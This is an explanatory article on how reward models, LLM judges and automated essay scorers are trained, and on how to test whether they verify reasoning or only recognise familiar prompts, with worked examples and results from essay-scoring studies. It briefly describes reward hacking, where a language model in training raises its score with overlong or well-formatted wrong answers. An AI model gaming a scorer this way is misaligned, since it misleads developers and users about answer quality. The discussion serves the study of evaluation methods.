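# Do reward models verify reasoning or recognize familiar answers? How to test a learned scorer

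## What a reward model is and what it might have learned

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question or task and one answer to it, and returns a number that is higher for better answers. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models because no team of people could grade every answer a language model produces during training. The reward model learns from a sample of answers graded by people or against an answer key, and then grades new answers itself.

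A prompt is the question or task to be answered, whether in an exam or a chat. Take the prompt "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount; what did it cost before?" The discounted price is 80% of the old one, so the old price was 40 / 0.8 = 50. A reward model may give this solution a high score because the steps are valid, or because its training data contained the same prompt and good answers to it looked like this one. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell which. The same problem arises with LLM judges and automated essay scoring engines. The general term for all such learned graders is scorer.

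### Training on preference pairs

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to turn a language model into a reward model. The developer joins the prompt and answer into one text and adds a small layer that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's hidden state. That sum is the score, r(x, y), for prompt x and answer y. This design doesn't force the score to depend on the prompt or on any particular part of the answer, so training determines which parts affect it.

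In the most common form of training, a labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer then needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

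Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 where the two scores are equal. If one answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the formula predicts that a labeler would pick the higher-scoring answer with probability σ(1.5), or about 0.82. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

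In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose the answer that scored 2.0, and 1.70 if the labeler chose the other. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability of 0.82. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a reward model's output as an absolute measurement.

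A reward model trained this way can learn to reward things other than correctness. The labels are human judgments, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward a wrong answer for its confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists length as a known bias, with longer answers getting higher scores because they are more likely to contain whatever the labeler was looking for.

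Each comparison is also between answers to the same prompt. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats each prompt as having its own Bradley-Terry model, with its own scoring function, and the reward model as a single set of parameters that has to stand in for all of them. The reward model can fit its training data by learning a rule that holds across prompts or by memorizing what the winning answer to each prompt looked like. Lambert describes a related problem from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, for which labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, and if a developer scatters those pairs through the training data, the reward model overfits, meaning it fits the examples it has seen at the expense of new ones. To avoid this, OpenAI kept all pairs from one prompt together in a single training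 update, and most developers go through the data only once.

### Training on correctness labels

For mathematics, code and other tasks with a checkable result, a developer can replace the preference with a correctness label z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model's output is then a probability p that the answer is correct, and training minimizes the binary cross-entropy:

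loss = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)]

An answer with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. This training does not require comparing two answers. A model that learns from one label for the whole answer is an outcome reward model, and the label normally depends only on the final result. Lambert notes that errors in the reasoning do not affect the label. For the shirt problem, the solution "20% of 40 is 8, and 40 + 8 = 50" would be labeled 1, and training would raise its score.

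A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only the whole. The loss is the same cross-entropy, summed over the steps, where each p depends on the prompt and the steps so far. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correctness labels, which record whether a step itself is right, from value labels, which record how likely the step is to lead to the correct final answer. Human annotators can supply correctness labels. To estimate value, developers usually have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the correct answer. A mistaken step gets a high value if the language model tends to recover from it, and a process reward model trained on value labels learns to score that step highly. A process reward model has therefore not necessarily been trained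 to find invalid steps.

### LLM judges and essay scoring engines

An LLM judge is a language model that has been prompted or further trained to give a verdict on answers in text. It may grade a single answer, choose between two, or compare an answer with a reference solution. In MT-Bench, a well-known chat evaluation, the judge is instructed to ignore the length and order of the answers. Whether a model complies has to be tested, even after further training. According to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the dominant training method has the judge write out some reasoning and then a verdict. The judge earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, so it gets the full reward even when it reaches the right verdict for a poor reason.

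Schools and testing companies have used learned scorers for much longer. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) recounts that early essay scoring engines fed measurable features of an essay, such as its length and range of vocabulary, into a regression that predicted the grade a human would give. The e-rater engine from ETS, the organization behind the GRE and TOEFL tests, learns a weight for each feature from essays that people have scored. According to ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* page, a prompt-specific scorer learns from answers to the same prompt that it later grades, while a generic scorer applies the same features and weights to every prompt, including new ones. ETS says the engine cannot read and describes it as suited to tasks that test the quality of writing rather than the truth of an essay's claims. In Texas, an automated engine did most of the initial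 grading on the state tests. Schools' requests for rescoring tripled within a year, and thousands of reading results improved after humans regraded the written answers, as Menchaca (2026) reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*.

### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, the scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After enough rounds, the model writes whatever the scorer rewards, including things unrelated to quality. Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score should measure. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used an LLM judge to reward answers to factual questions, warns that a weaker judge may mislead training by accepting overlong wrong answers as correct.

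In best-of-n, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This involves no training. Developers use reward models to filter machine-written training data, according to Liu and colleagues. Scorers also rank finished models, so a scorer's errors can change which model looks better.

A scorer that only recognizes good answers to known prompts could work quite well on a fixed exam. But in reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, it has to score answers that were not in its training data, often to new prompts.

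### Five things a scorer could have learned

A scorer may have learned an answer template, which is the wording, layout and content typical of high-scoring answers to one particular prompt. It then gives high scores to whatever resembles the template. A recalled answer is narrower, consisting only of the correct final result for a known prompt, stored rather than worked out. A scorer that relies on recalled answers has linked the shirt prompt to 50, and its score depends on whether 50 appears at the end.

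Surface cues are features, such as length or formatting, that correlate with high scores on any prompt but do not make an answer correct. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found that small reward models relied too heavily on simple cues, including length, when scoring preference pairs from outside their training data.

A reward model might have learned to score internal consistency, which is how well the steps of an answer fit one another, whether or not they answer the prompt. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar explanation, based on experiments with math problems. Deleting the question affected the scores less than any other change tested. But changing the numbers in the question affected them strongly, so those models probably didn't score internal consistency alone.

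The remaining possibility is verification, where the score depends on whether the steps are valid and answer the prompt given. Developers want this from a scorer of reasoning, and they tend to assume they have it when the scorer's accuracy is high. Real scorers can mix several of these possibilities, so a score might depend partly on length and partly on coherence. The pure cases are still worth distinguishing because they would give some answers different scores.

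### Four answers to the shirt problem

Suppose that a scorer receives these four answers to the shirt prompt:

- (A) "After the discount the shirt costs 80% of the old price. 40 / 0.8 = 50."
- (B) A page-long solution with headings, a list of the known facts and a boxed result, which undoes the discount by adding 20%: 40 × 1.2 = 48.
- (C) "After the discount the shirt costs 75% of the old price. 40 / 0.75 = 53.33." This would be right for a 25% discount.
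- (D) "20% of 40 is 8, and 40 + 8 = 50."

Suppose also that the high-scoring answers to this prompt in the training data all divide 40 by 0.8 and give 50 as the final answer. The five pure scorers would then produce the following results, where "accept" means a high score.

| What the scorer has learned | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer template | accept | reject | reject | reject |
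| Recalled answer | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Surface cues | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Internal consistency | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| Verification | accept | reject | reject | reject |

The surface-cue scorer ranks the long wrong solution above the plain correct one, so best-of-4 selection among these answers would give the user 48. The consistency scorer also accepts B, because the multiplication is right and the result follows from it, but B answers a different question, what 40 plus 20% is. It accepts C too, which is sound for a discount that the prompt does not mention. It rejects only D, because 40 + 8 is not 50.

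Strong models also misgrade answers like D. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took math problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping a valid final answer, for example by shuffling the steps or removing an essential one. Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine models they tested, graded 83.4% of these solutions correctly, and GPT-5 graded 51.6% correctly. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems when asked directly. In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves and then confirmed that the solution reached the same answer. Process reward models failed in similar ways. Solving the problem and comparing final answers gives the same verdicts on A to D as recalling the answer, but it doesn't rely on memory of the prompt, so a model that can solve new problems can also do this on new prompts.

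The table's rows for the answer template and for verification are identical, so these four answers can't tell the two scorers apart. (A looser template, made of phrases without the numbers, would accept C and so could be distinguished from verification.) A correct solution by an unusual route might separate them. For example, 40 is four fifths of the old price, so one fifth is 10 and the whole is 50. A scorer that verifies should accept this solution, while one that depends on the usual wording may not.

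The other way to separate them is to change the prompt, for example to one about a jacket that costs 45 dollars after a 25% discount, so that the old price was 60. A scorer that depends on the template or the recalled answer for the shirt can't use either here, and its accuracy should fall towards chance. A scorer that depends on length, formatting or coherence can still use those cues. If the correct answers in the new test are also the more coherent ones, which is likely when the wrong answers come from muddled reasoning, a scorer that measures only coherence will reach high accuracy on prompts it has never seen. Poor results on new prompts therefore suggest that the scorer relies on templates or recalled answers, but good results do not establish that it verifies reasoning. To test for verification, a developer needs wrong answers that are coherent and well presented, like B and C, and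 right results with broken steps, like D.

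## What essay scoring learned from scorers built for one prompt and for all prompts

Testing companies dealt with new prompts long before reward models existed. A prompt-specific scorer needs up to several hundred human-graded essays before it can grade a prompt, and a large exam may use more than a hundred prompts. A generic scorer avoids this extra grading, if it agrees with human graders about as well on prompts it has never seen. Studies that compare the two therefore measure how much of a scorer's accuracy comes from having seen other answers to the same prompt.

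### From Page's regression to a fixed set of features

Ellis Page built the first essay scoring program, Project Essay Grade, in 1966. He wanted to measure intrinsic qualities of writing, which he called trins, but a computer of that time could only count things. So he used about 30 stand-ins, which he called proxes, such as average sentence length and the number of paragraphs. According to Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, the program combined them by multiple regression:

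score = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + bₙfₙ

Here each f is the value of one feature in the essay, and the regression finds the weights b that best fit the human grades. Any surface cue can receive a weight this way.

The first version of e-rater, which ETS introduced in 1997, took this approach further. It computed about 60 linguistic features, including the number of auxiliary subjunctives. For each prompt, it then ran a stepwise regression, which adds or drops features according to how much they improve the prediction, and usually kept 8 to 12. The scorer could use different features as well as different weights for two prompts in the same exam, so the same strength in writing might raise the score on one prompt and have no effect on the other.

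The Intelligent Essay Assessor, from the University of Colorado, appeared in the same year and focused on content, though measures of style and mechanics also counted toward the total score. It used latent semantic analysis, which builds a table of which words occur in which documents from a collection of relevant texts, such as textbooks. The method then compresses the table so that words from similar contexts get similar coordinates. Each essay also gets coordinates, and its content score depends on the grades of the essays closest to it. The content score works almost purely as an answer template, since an essay does well by resembling good essays on the same subject.

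Both engines agreed well with human graders. On 13 prompts from the GMAT, an entrance exam for business schools, the first e-rater's scores correlated with a human grader's at 0.79 to 0.87, while two humans' scores correlated at 0.82 to 0.89. A study of 1,363 GMAT essays found a correlation of 0.86 between the Intelligent Essay Assessor's scores and human scores, about the same as between two humans. But both were trained on graded essays for the same prompts, so these figures don't measure how well the engines score essays on new prompts.

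In 2003, ETS replaced the stepwise selection with a fixed set of 12 features. Version 2 of e-rater measured errors of grammar, usage, mechanics and style, the number and length of discourse units (such as the thesis, main ideas and conclusion), word difficulty and repetition, and essay length. Only two of the 12 features compared the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same prompt. Regression still set most of the weights, but the developers fixed the weight of essay length by hand to keep it from dominating the score. Because every prompt now used the same features, ETS could drop the two vocabulary features and use one set of weights for all prompts.

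Bennett and Ben-Simon also had two committees of writing experts decide how much each feature should count in scoring essays from NAEP, the US national school assessment. One committee saw the regression's weights first and moved towards them. On other prompts of the same genre, the regression weights did best, the informed committee's weights did slightly worse, and the other committee's were further behind. So the features that predicted grades on one prompt also predicted them on others, even where experts thought other qualities of the writing should count for more.

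### Quadratic weighted kappa

Most studies of essay scoring report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of how well two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Ridley, He and colleagues (2020), in *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, give the usual definition for a scale with R possible scores:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (R − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human scored i and the machine scored j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if both graders gave each score as often as they actually did but assigned the scores to essays at random. The weight w is proportional to the square of the difference between the two scores, so it is 0 when they agree, and a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error.

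Suppose that a human and a machine grade ten essays on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Machine: 1 | Machine: 2 | Machine: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Human: 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The two graders agree on six essays and differ by one point on four. A one-point difference has weight 1/4, so the upper sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Both graders gave three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. By chance, each of the four cells with a one-point difference would hold 3 × 4 / 10 = 1.2 essays, and each of the two cells with a two-point difference would hold 3 × 3 / 10 = 0.9. The lower sum is 4 × 1.2 × 1/4 + 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 3, so kappa is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

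Now suppose another machine agrees with the human on eight essays, but gives a 3 to one of the human's 1s and a 1 to one of the human's 3s. Its kappa is 0.33. A machine that gives every essay a 2 agrees with the human four times out of ten and has a kappa of 0. Testing programs commonly require a kappa of at least 0.70. Kappa also depends on the scale and on how widely the grades spread, so it is better to compare a machine's kappa with the agreement between two humans on the same essays than with a kappa from a different exam.

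### Generic and prompt-specific e-rater on 278 prompts

The most direct comparison is an ETS study, *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010), which used essays from three writing tasks. Two came from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Test-takers critique a short argument in the argument task (139 prompts) and give their own opinion on a topic in the issue task (113 prompts). They also give their own opinion in the third task, the independent task (26 prompts) of the TOEFL, an English exam for people with another first language. The data included up to 3,000 essays for each GRE prompt and more than 205,000 TOEFL test records.

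They compared three versions of e-rater, which by then had eight features of form and two of vocabulary:

- The generic version used the eight features of form. To grade a prompt, it took its weights from a regression on essays from all the other prompts in the same task.
- A prompt-specific version used the same eight features, with weights from a regression on essays that answered the prompt itself.
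- A second prompt-specific version added the two vocabulary features, which measure how similar the essay's words are to those of essays at each score level on the same prompt.

Each version graded essays that had played no part in its training. The table gives the average kappa with the first human grader.

| Task | Second human | Generic | Prompt-specific, form only | Prompt-specific, with vocabulary |
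|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE argument | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| GRE issue | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| TOEFL independent | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

On the two opinion tasks, training on the prompt made almost no difference. On the argument task, fitting the weights to the prompt added 0.01, and including the prompt's vocabulary added another 0.03. The generic version did worse there mostly because it lacked information about content.

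In the opinion tasks, e-rater agreed with the first human more closely than the second human did. This doesn't make it the better judge. A regression on thousands of grades averages out individual graders' lapses and preferences, whereas a second human's grades reflect their own.

The weights suggest what the scores measured. In the version with vocabulary, the features for organization and development together carried about 60% of the weight on all three tasks. E-rater based organization on the number of discourse units and development on the number of words per unit, and multiplying these two numbers gives roughly the length of the essay. Vocabulary carried 20% of the weight on the argument task, 11% on the issue task and 6% on the TOEFL. The generic version had similar weights, with vocabulary's share spread over the other features.

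The generic version's scores could also run too high or too low on a whole prompt. On the argument task, its average score for a prompt differed from the human average by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the prompt-specific versions. Some of this difference may be because the human graders were stricter on some prompts than on others. Attali and colleagues checked this against the GRE verbal test, which ETS adjusts so that scores mean the same on every test date. By that standard, the generic scores were no less consistent across prompts than the human ones. A prompt-specific scorer matches the human average more closely partly because it reproduces any differences in the graders' strictness.

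Attali and colleagues concluded that content has no important role in how people grade essays of these kinds. In an earlier study, however, raters had assigned about 30% of the weight to the analysis of the topic. Attali and colleagues answer that raters' beliefs about their own grading may not match what their grades depend on. That may be right, but the experiment can't settle it, because similarity of vocabulary is a weak measure of content. An essay that finds the flaw in an argument can use nearly the same words as one that misses it. The small gain on the opinion tasks shows only that word overlap adds little once e-rater has measured form, so graders may still have considered what the essays said.

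The generic version transferred to new prompts because it measured form, and the link between form and grades hardly changes from one opinion prompt to the next. People who write long, organized essays with few errors tend to get good grades whatever the topic. A scorer that measures only coherence could do well on new math problems for the same reason. The generic version lost the most on the task where graders judged a critique of a particular argument. The link between form and grades also depends on people writing in good faith and weakens once test-takers learn what the engine counts.

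In a later ETS study, *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*, Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) recommended a prompt-specific scorer for the argument task and, for the issue task, generic weights with a separate intercept for each prompt. The intercept, the constant b₀ in the regression, corrects scores that run too high or too low on a whole prompt without changing the rest of the formula. In both tasks, e-rater served only to check the human grade, and the largest acceptable difference was half a point.

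*Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the TOEFL Independent and Integrated* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended generic scorers for both TOEFL writing tasks. *Evaluation of e-rater for the Praxis I Writing Test* (Ramineni, Trapani and Williamson, 2015) did the same for an exam for future teachers. The recommendation is surprising for the TOEFL's integrated task, where test-takers write about a passage and a lecture, and content matters a great deal. But a human grader could still judge the content, and e-rater's score contributed to the result only if it came within one point of the human's, compared with 1.5 points for the independent task.

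### Neural scorers and the words of the prompt

The choice between prompt-specific and generic scorers began to matter more with neural networks, because they learn features from the words of the essay without needing hand-built ones, and many of those words belong to the topic. *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training* (Bexte, Ding and Horbach, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about a supposed face on Mars. A scorer trained on that prompt alone may treat "aliens" and "Mars" as evidence of quality, and neither word helps with an essay on another subject.

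Much of the research uses ASAP, a dataset from a public competition in 2012. It contains 12,978 essays by US students in grades 7 to 10, written in response to eight prompts. Some prompts ask for an argument, some for a story, and some for a response to a text. The scoring scales range from 0–3 on some prompts to 0–60 on another. When the training and test essays answer the same prompt, good neural scorers reach kappas of about 0.75 to 0.80. To test a scorer on new prompts, researchers train it on essays from seven prompts, test it on essays from the eighth, and repeat until each prompt has been held out once.

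Ridley and colleagues ran this test on two neural networks that take words as input, and on variants whose input contained less information about the topic. One variant replaced each word with its part of speech, so "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful" both become pronoun, verb, noun, verb, adjective. Another used 86 features that don't depend on the prompt, covering length, readability, sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary and sentiment.

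| What the scorer worked from | Average kappa on held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| Words, simpler network | 0.286 |
| Words, stronger network | 0.435 |
| Parts of speech, stronger network | 0.490 |
| Words and 86 features, stronger network | 0.590 |
| 86 features alone | 0.641 |
| Parts of speech and 86 features | 0.686 |

A linear formula using only the 86 features scored 0.641, and combining those features with a neural network that worked from words lowered the score to 0.590. What the network learned from the words of seven prompts made its scoring worse on the eighth. A developer who tested only on familiar prompts would have concluded that the words helped.

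Ridley and colleagues rescaled each feature separately for every prompt, so that the lowest value among the essays on that prompt became 0 and the highest became 1. An essay therefore counted as long if it was long for its prompt. This rescaling needs no human grades, but it needs a batch of essays on the new prompt. The method still worked well when only a tenth of the essays were available for rescaling. A reward model that grades a single answer to a new prompt has no such batch.

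Other methods depend more heavily on ungraded essays from the new prompt. One system, TDNN, uses features of form to guess which essays are best and worst, then trains a neural network on those guesses as if they were grades. Its published score matched Ridley and colleagues' 0.686, but it scored considerably lower when they tried to reproduce it. A modified version scored 0.658 with all the ungraded essays and 0.556 with a tenth of them. Li and Ng (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, return to the idea of adapting a scorer to the new prompt's essays without further grading, this time with classroom use in mind. They also note that there has been little analysis of why the best cross-prompt scorers work.

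Progress on ASAP has been slow. *Towards Prompt Generalization* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that predict both an overall grade and separate grades for traits such as content and organization. On held-out prompts, a system from 2021 reached a kappa of 0.670 for the overall grade, and no later system in the comparison exceeded 0.674. Trait grades improved more.

The trait results also suggest that form does not always transfer. Conventions, the trait that covers spelling and punctuation, had the lowest kappas, at most 0.472 compared with 0.597 for content, even though it should depend on the prompt less than any other trait. When Do and colleagues gave their scorer a grammatically corrected copy of each essay alongside the original, the kappa for conventions rose only from 0.437 to 0.451. Perhaps the graders of different prompts applied different standards, in which case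 no scorer could transfer well.

Generic scorers did better on a larger dataset. PERSUADE contains over 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, graded from 1 to 6. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024) ran nine scoring methods on 20,626 of these essays, covering 12 prompts. The best prompt-specific scorer, a small version of the language model BERT, had an average kappa of 0.811. The best scorer on held-out prompts was a support vector machine, a standard method from before the rise of neural networks. It used features such as readability and the number of grammar errors, and reached 0.744.

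The same kind of support vector machine scored only 0.733 when it trained on the target prompt and could use essay length and the words themselves. In this case, graded essays on other prompts helped at least as much as knowledge of the prompt. The result also shows that a generic scorer can do well without counting length directly. The neural methods transferred less well. The system of Ridley and colleagues scored 0.680, and TDNN scored 0.450, with a kappa of 0.090 on one prompt. The support vector machine's results varied widely across prompts, from 0.835 on its best to 0.557 on its worst.

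Bexte and colleagues changed how they paired training essays to try to stop a neural scorer from using the words of the prompt. Their scorer takes an essay and a reference essay with a known grade, and predicts the difference between their grades. Normally both essays answer the same prompt, so the scorer can learn which topic words separate good answers from bad. Bexte and colleagues instead paired essays on different prompts, where a word like "Mars" is of little use. In the most extreme case, this raised the kappa on new prompts from 0.26 to 0.55, and the benefit grew as the training data covered more prompts.

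Reward models usually learn from two answers to the same prompt, the arrangement that transferred worse here. The comparison is limited because preference data for reward models covers thousands of prompts, while Bexte and colleagues had at most 15, so topic words from any one prompt would have less influence. Pairs from different prompts are also easy to construct when essays are graded on a common scale, but it is hard to say which of two answers to different questions is better.

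### New answers, new questions and new subjects

Essays on held-out prompts are new in more than one way, since both the question and its subject may be unfamiliar. Research on short-answer grading separates the two. A short-answer scorer compares a student's sentence or two with a reference answer and decides whether the student is right, so content matters more than style. The SemEval-2013 task on student responses, a public competition with questions from school science and basic electronics, used three kinds of test data:

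- Unseen answers are new answers to questions that also appear in the training data.
- Unseen questions are different questions about subjects in the training data.
- Unseen domains are questions about subjects that do not appear in the training data at all.

Suppose the training data includes the question "Why does the bulb go out when the switch is open?" Another student's reply to that question is an unseen answer. A question about why a second bulb stays lit is an unseen question, and a question about why seeds need water belongs to an unseen domain.

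Comparing the three results is more informative than looking at any one of them. If accuracy is lower on unseen questions than on unseen answers, the scorer was relying on answer templates or recalled answers. If accuracy drops only on unseen domains, the scorer learned a subject's vocabulary or facts, which carry over from one question about circuits to the next. Steady accuracy on all three would rule out both explanations, but the scorer could still be relying on surface cues. Attali and colleagues tested the prompt-specific versions of e-rater on unseen answers and the generic version on unseen questions.

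Bexte and colleagues report that, in earlier work on short answers, scorers that compared each answer with a reference did not do well on new questions, even though the reference supplies the content. Such a scorer can still learn which kinds of similarity mattered on its training questions.

### Language models on new prompts

Large language models start with much broader knowledge than the networks in the ASAP studies, and some transfer more evenly across prompts. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B fine-tuned on 480 TOEFL essays. Those essays answered two prompts, one about cooperation and one about choosing what to study. The model was given the grading rubric, the prompt and the essay, and learned to output only a score. Gayed then had it grade 12,100 essays on eight other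 TOEFL prompts.

Human grades for these essays are public only as three bands (low, medium and high), so Gayed converted the model's scores to the same bands. The model chose the same band as the human graders for 77.8% of the essays, with a kappa of 0.702. Kappa ranged only from 0.677 to 0.730 across prompts, and the differences in accuracy between prompts were no larger than chance would explain. Two of the new prompts resembled the training prompts in theme. Kappa was 0.716 on those two and 0.698 on the other six, and the rates of agreement were almost identical.

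Liu, Lu and Qi, in a study Gayed cites, trained versions of GPT on essays from the same eight prompts that they later tested, and reached a kappa of 0.81 on the three bands. That is about 0.11 higher than Gemma's kappa on new prompts, but the change of prompts may account for only part of the difference, because the GPT models had also trained on 3,192 essays, more than six times as many as Gemma. This is a closer comparison than an earlier test of the same type of model as Gemma on the two training prompts, which gave a kappa of 0.828 but used scores in half-point steps instead of three bands. GPT-3 without any training on graded essays reached only 0.388 on this collection.

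All the prompts in Gayed's test called for the same kind of opinion essay, a kind on which the generic e-rater had also done well. The model's results were consistent across prompts but differed by the writer's first language. Among essays that human graders had put in the same band, the model scored those by German speakers an average of 0.55 standard deviations above the band's mean and those by Japanese and Korean speakers 0.34 below it. It raised 51% of the low-band essays by speakers of European languages to medium, compared with 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages.

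The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of them, but the model underrated Korean speakers and overrated Spanish speakers relative to their bands. Gayed suggests that because the bands are broad, German speakers' essays may have been better than others in the same band. Alternatively, he suggests, the model may have responded to features of sentence structure and organization that come from a writer's first language and aren't in the rubric. Kappas for each prompt could not have revealed the pattern, because every prompt had essays by speakers of all 11 languages.

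### Language models on new rubrics

Scorers may also have to apply criteria that were not in their training data. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, tested this on 500 essays from PERSUADE. People had graded each essay on six five-level rubrics for critical thinking, such as the use of counterarguments and the avoidance of logical fallacies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on four rubrics and tested it on the other two, repeating this until they had tested all six. The model always received a written description of the rubric it had to apply.

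Their main measure was macro F1. For each level, F1 combines the proportion of essays the model put at that level that belonged there with the proportion of essays belonging there that the model found. Macro F1 is the average over the levels, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common ones.

| Scorer | Macro F1 on new rubrics | Exact level correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama without training on essays | 0.222 | 37.2% |
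| Llama trained on other essays and other rubrics | 0.353 | 39.9% |
| The same, also trained to predict six general traits | 0.403 | 43.6% |
| Llama trained on the test essays under other rubrics | 0.431 | 47.0% |
| GPT-5 without training on essays | 0.450 | 53.2% |

The six traits were properties that recur across the rubrics, such as how clearly an essay states its claim and how well it connects the claim to evidence. Another language model labeled the essays for these traits, and no human checked the labels. Learning to predict these labels raised macro F1 by 0.05 when both the essays and the rubrics were new. When Llama also had to write out the observations behind the labels, macro F1 fell to 0.329, below that of the model that used no traits.

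GPT-5 did best with only the rubric description, but it still put nearly half of the essays at the wrong level. New criteria seem harder for these models than new opinion prompts, although the two kinds of result use different measures and scales.

In the fourth row of the table, Llama had trained on the test essays themselves, with their human grades on the other four rubrics, but had never seen a grade on the rubrics it was about to apply. Its macro F1 rose from 0.353 to 0.431. A likely reason is that strong essays tend to get good grades on most criteria, so a model that has learned an essay's other grades can guess the missing ones without applying the new rubric. A test that changes the criteria but reuses the training essays may therefore overstate how well a scorer follows new criteria.

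## Testing a scorer on prompts it was not trained on

Researchers who study automated essay scoring measure transfer by training a scorer on essays from some prompts and testing it on essays from another. Developers can test reward models and LLM judges the same way, but keeping the training and test prompts separate is harder. Preference datasets contain tens of thousands of prompts, and many are copies or paraphrases of others. The answers also come from language models, each with its own style, so a scorer's training data may have included the same prompt, answers from the same model, or both.

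### Splitting the data

The developer should assign each prompt, with all its answers, to either training or testing. Suppose each prompt has four graded answers, and the developer instead assigns each answer at random to the training set (80%) or the test set (20%). A test answer's prompt is then new to the scorer only if the other three answers also went to the test set. The probability of that is 0.2³, or 0.8%, so more than 99% of test answers would belong to prompts the scorer had seen in training.

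The next step is to find near-duplicates and keep each group of them on one side of the split. The usual tool is n-gram matching, which flags two texts if they share a run of n consecutive words or tokens. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced a series of open reward models, used it to clean their training data. It removed every example that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark prompt, then repeated the check with runs as short as five tokens, this time including the answers. About 23% of the examples flagged in the first round were false alarms.

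Short matches cause more false alarms in writing tasks, where many prompts use the same stock phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore removed a training prompt only for an exact match, or for an n-gram match plus a shared detail such as a named person or a quoted title. This rule removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. There may have been little overlap to find, but a rule this narrow would also miss many paraphrases.

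String matching can miss paraphrased problems. "After 20% off, a shirt is $40. What was the original price?" is the same shirt problem, but it shares no long run of words with the first version. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) showed that paraphrased or translated test questions easily get past string matching. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on such variants scored as well on the benchmarks as GPT-4, which was a far stronger model at the time. The paper proposes using a language model to look for matches in meaning.

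A loose template might carry over between problems that differ only in their numbers, like the shirt and jacket problems, so a developer needs to decide separately how to handle them. The developer can put these variants in a separate test set and compare the results with those on unrelated prompts.

Finally, the developer crosses familiar and new prompts with familiar and new answer-writing models. This gives four test sets:

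- new answers to training prompts, by models whose answers were in the training data
- answers to new prompts, by those same models
- answers to training prompts, by other models
- answers to new prompts, by other models

The fourth set is closest to how developers use a scorer, but a low score on it could have two causes. The second and third sets show how much each cause contributes.

### Four test sets from UltraFeedback

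Hong and colleagues built these four sets from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers drawn from a pool of 17 language models. After removing duplicates, they trained reward models on two of the four answers to each of 51,200 prompts. The first test set used the other two answers to those prompts, and the second used the remaining prompts. For the third set, four other models wrote new answers to the training prompts, and for the fourth, they answered the remaining prompts. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, decided which answers were better, so the results measure agreement with ArmoRM, not with people.

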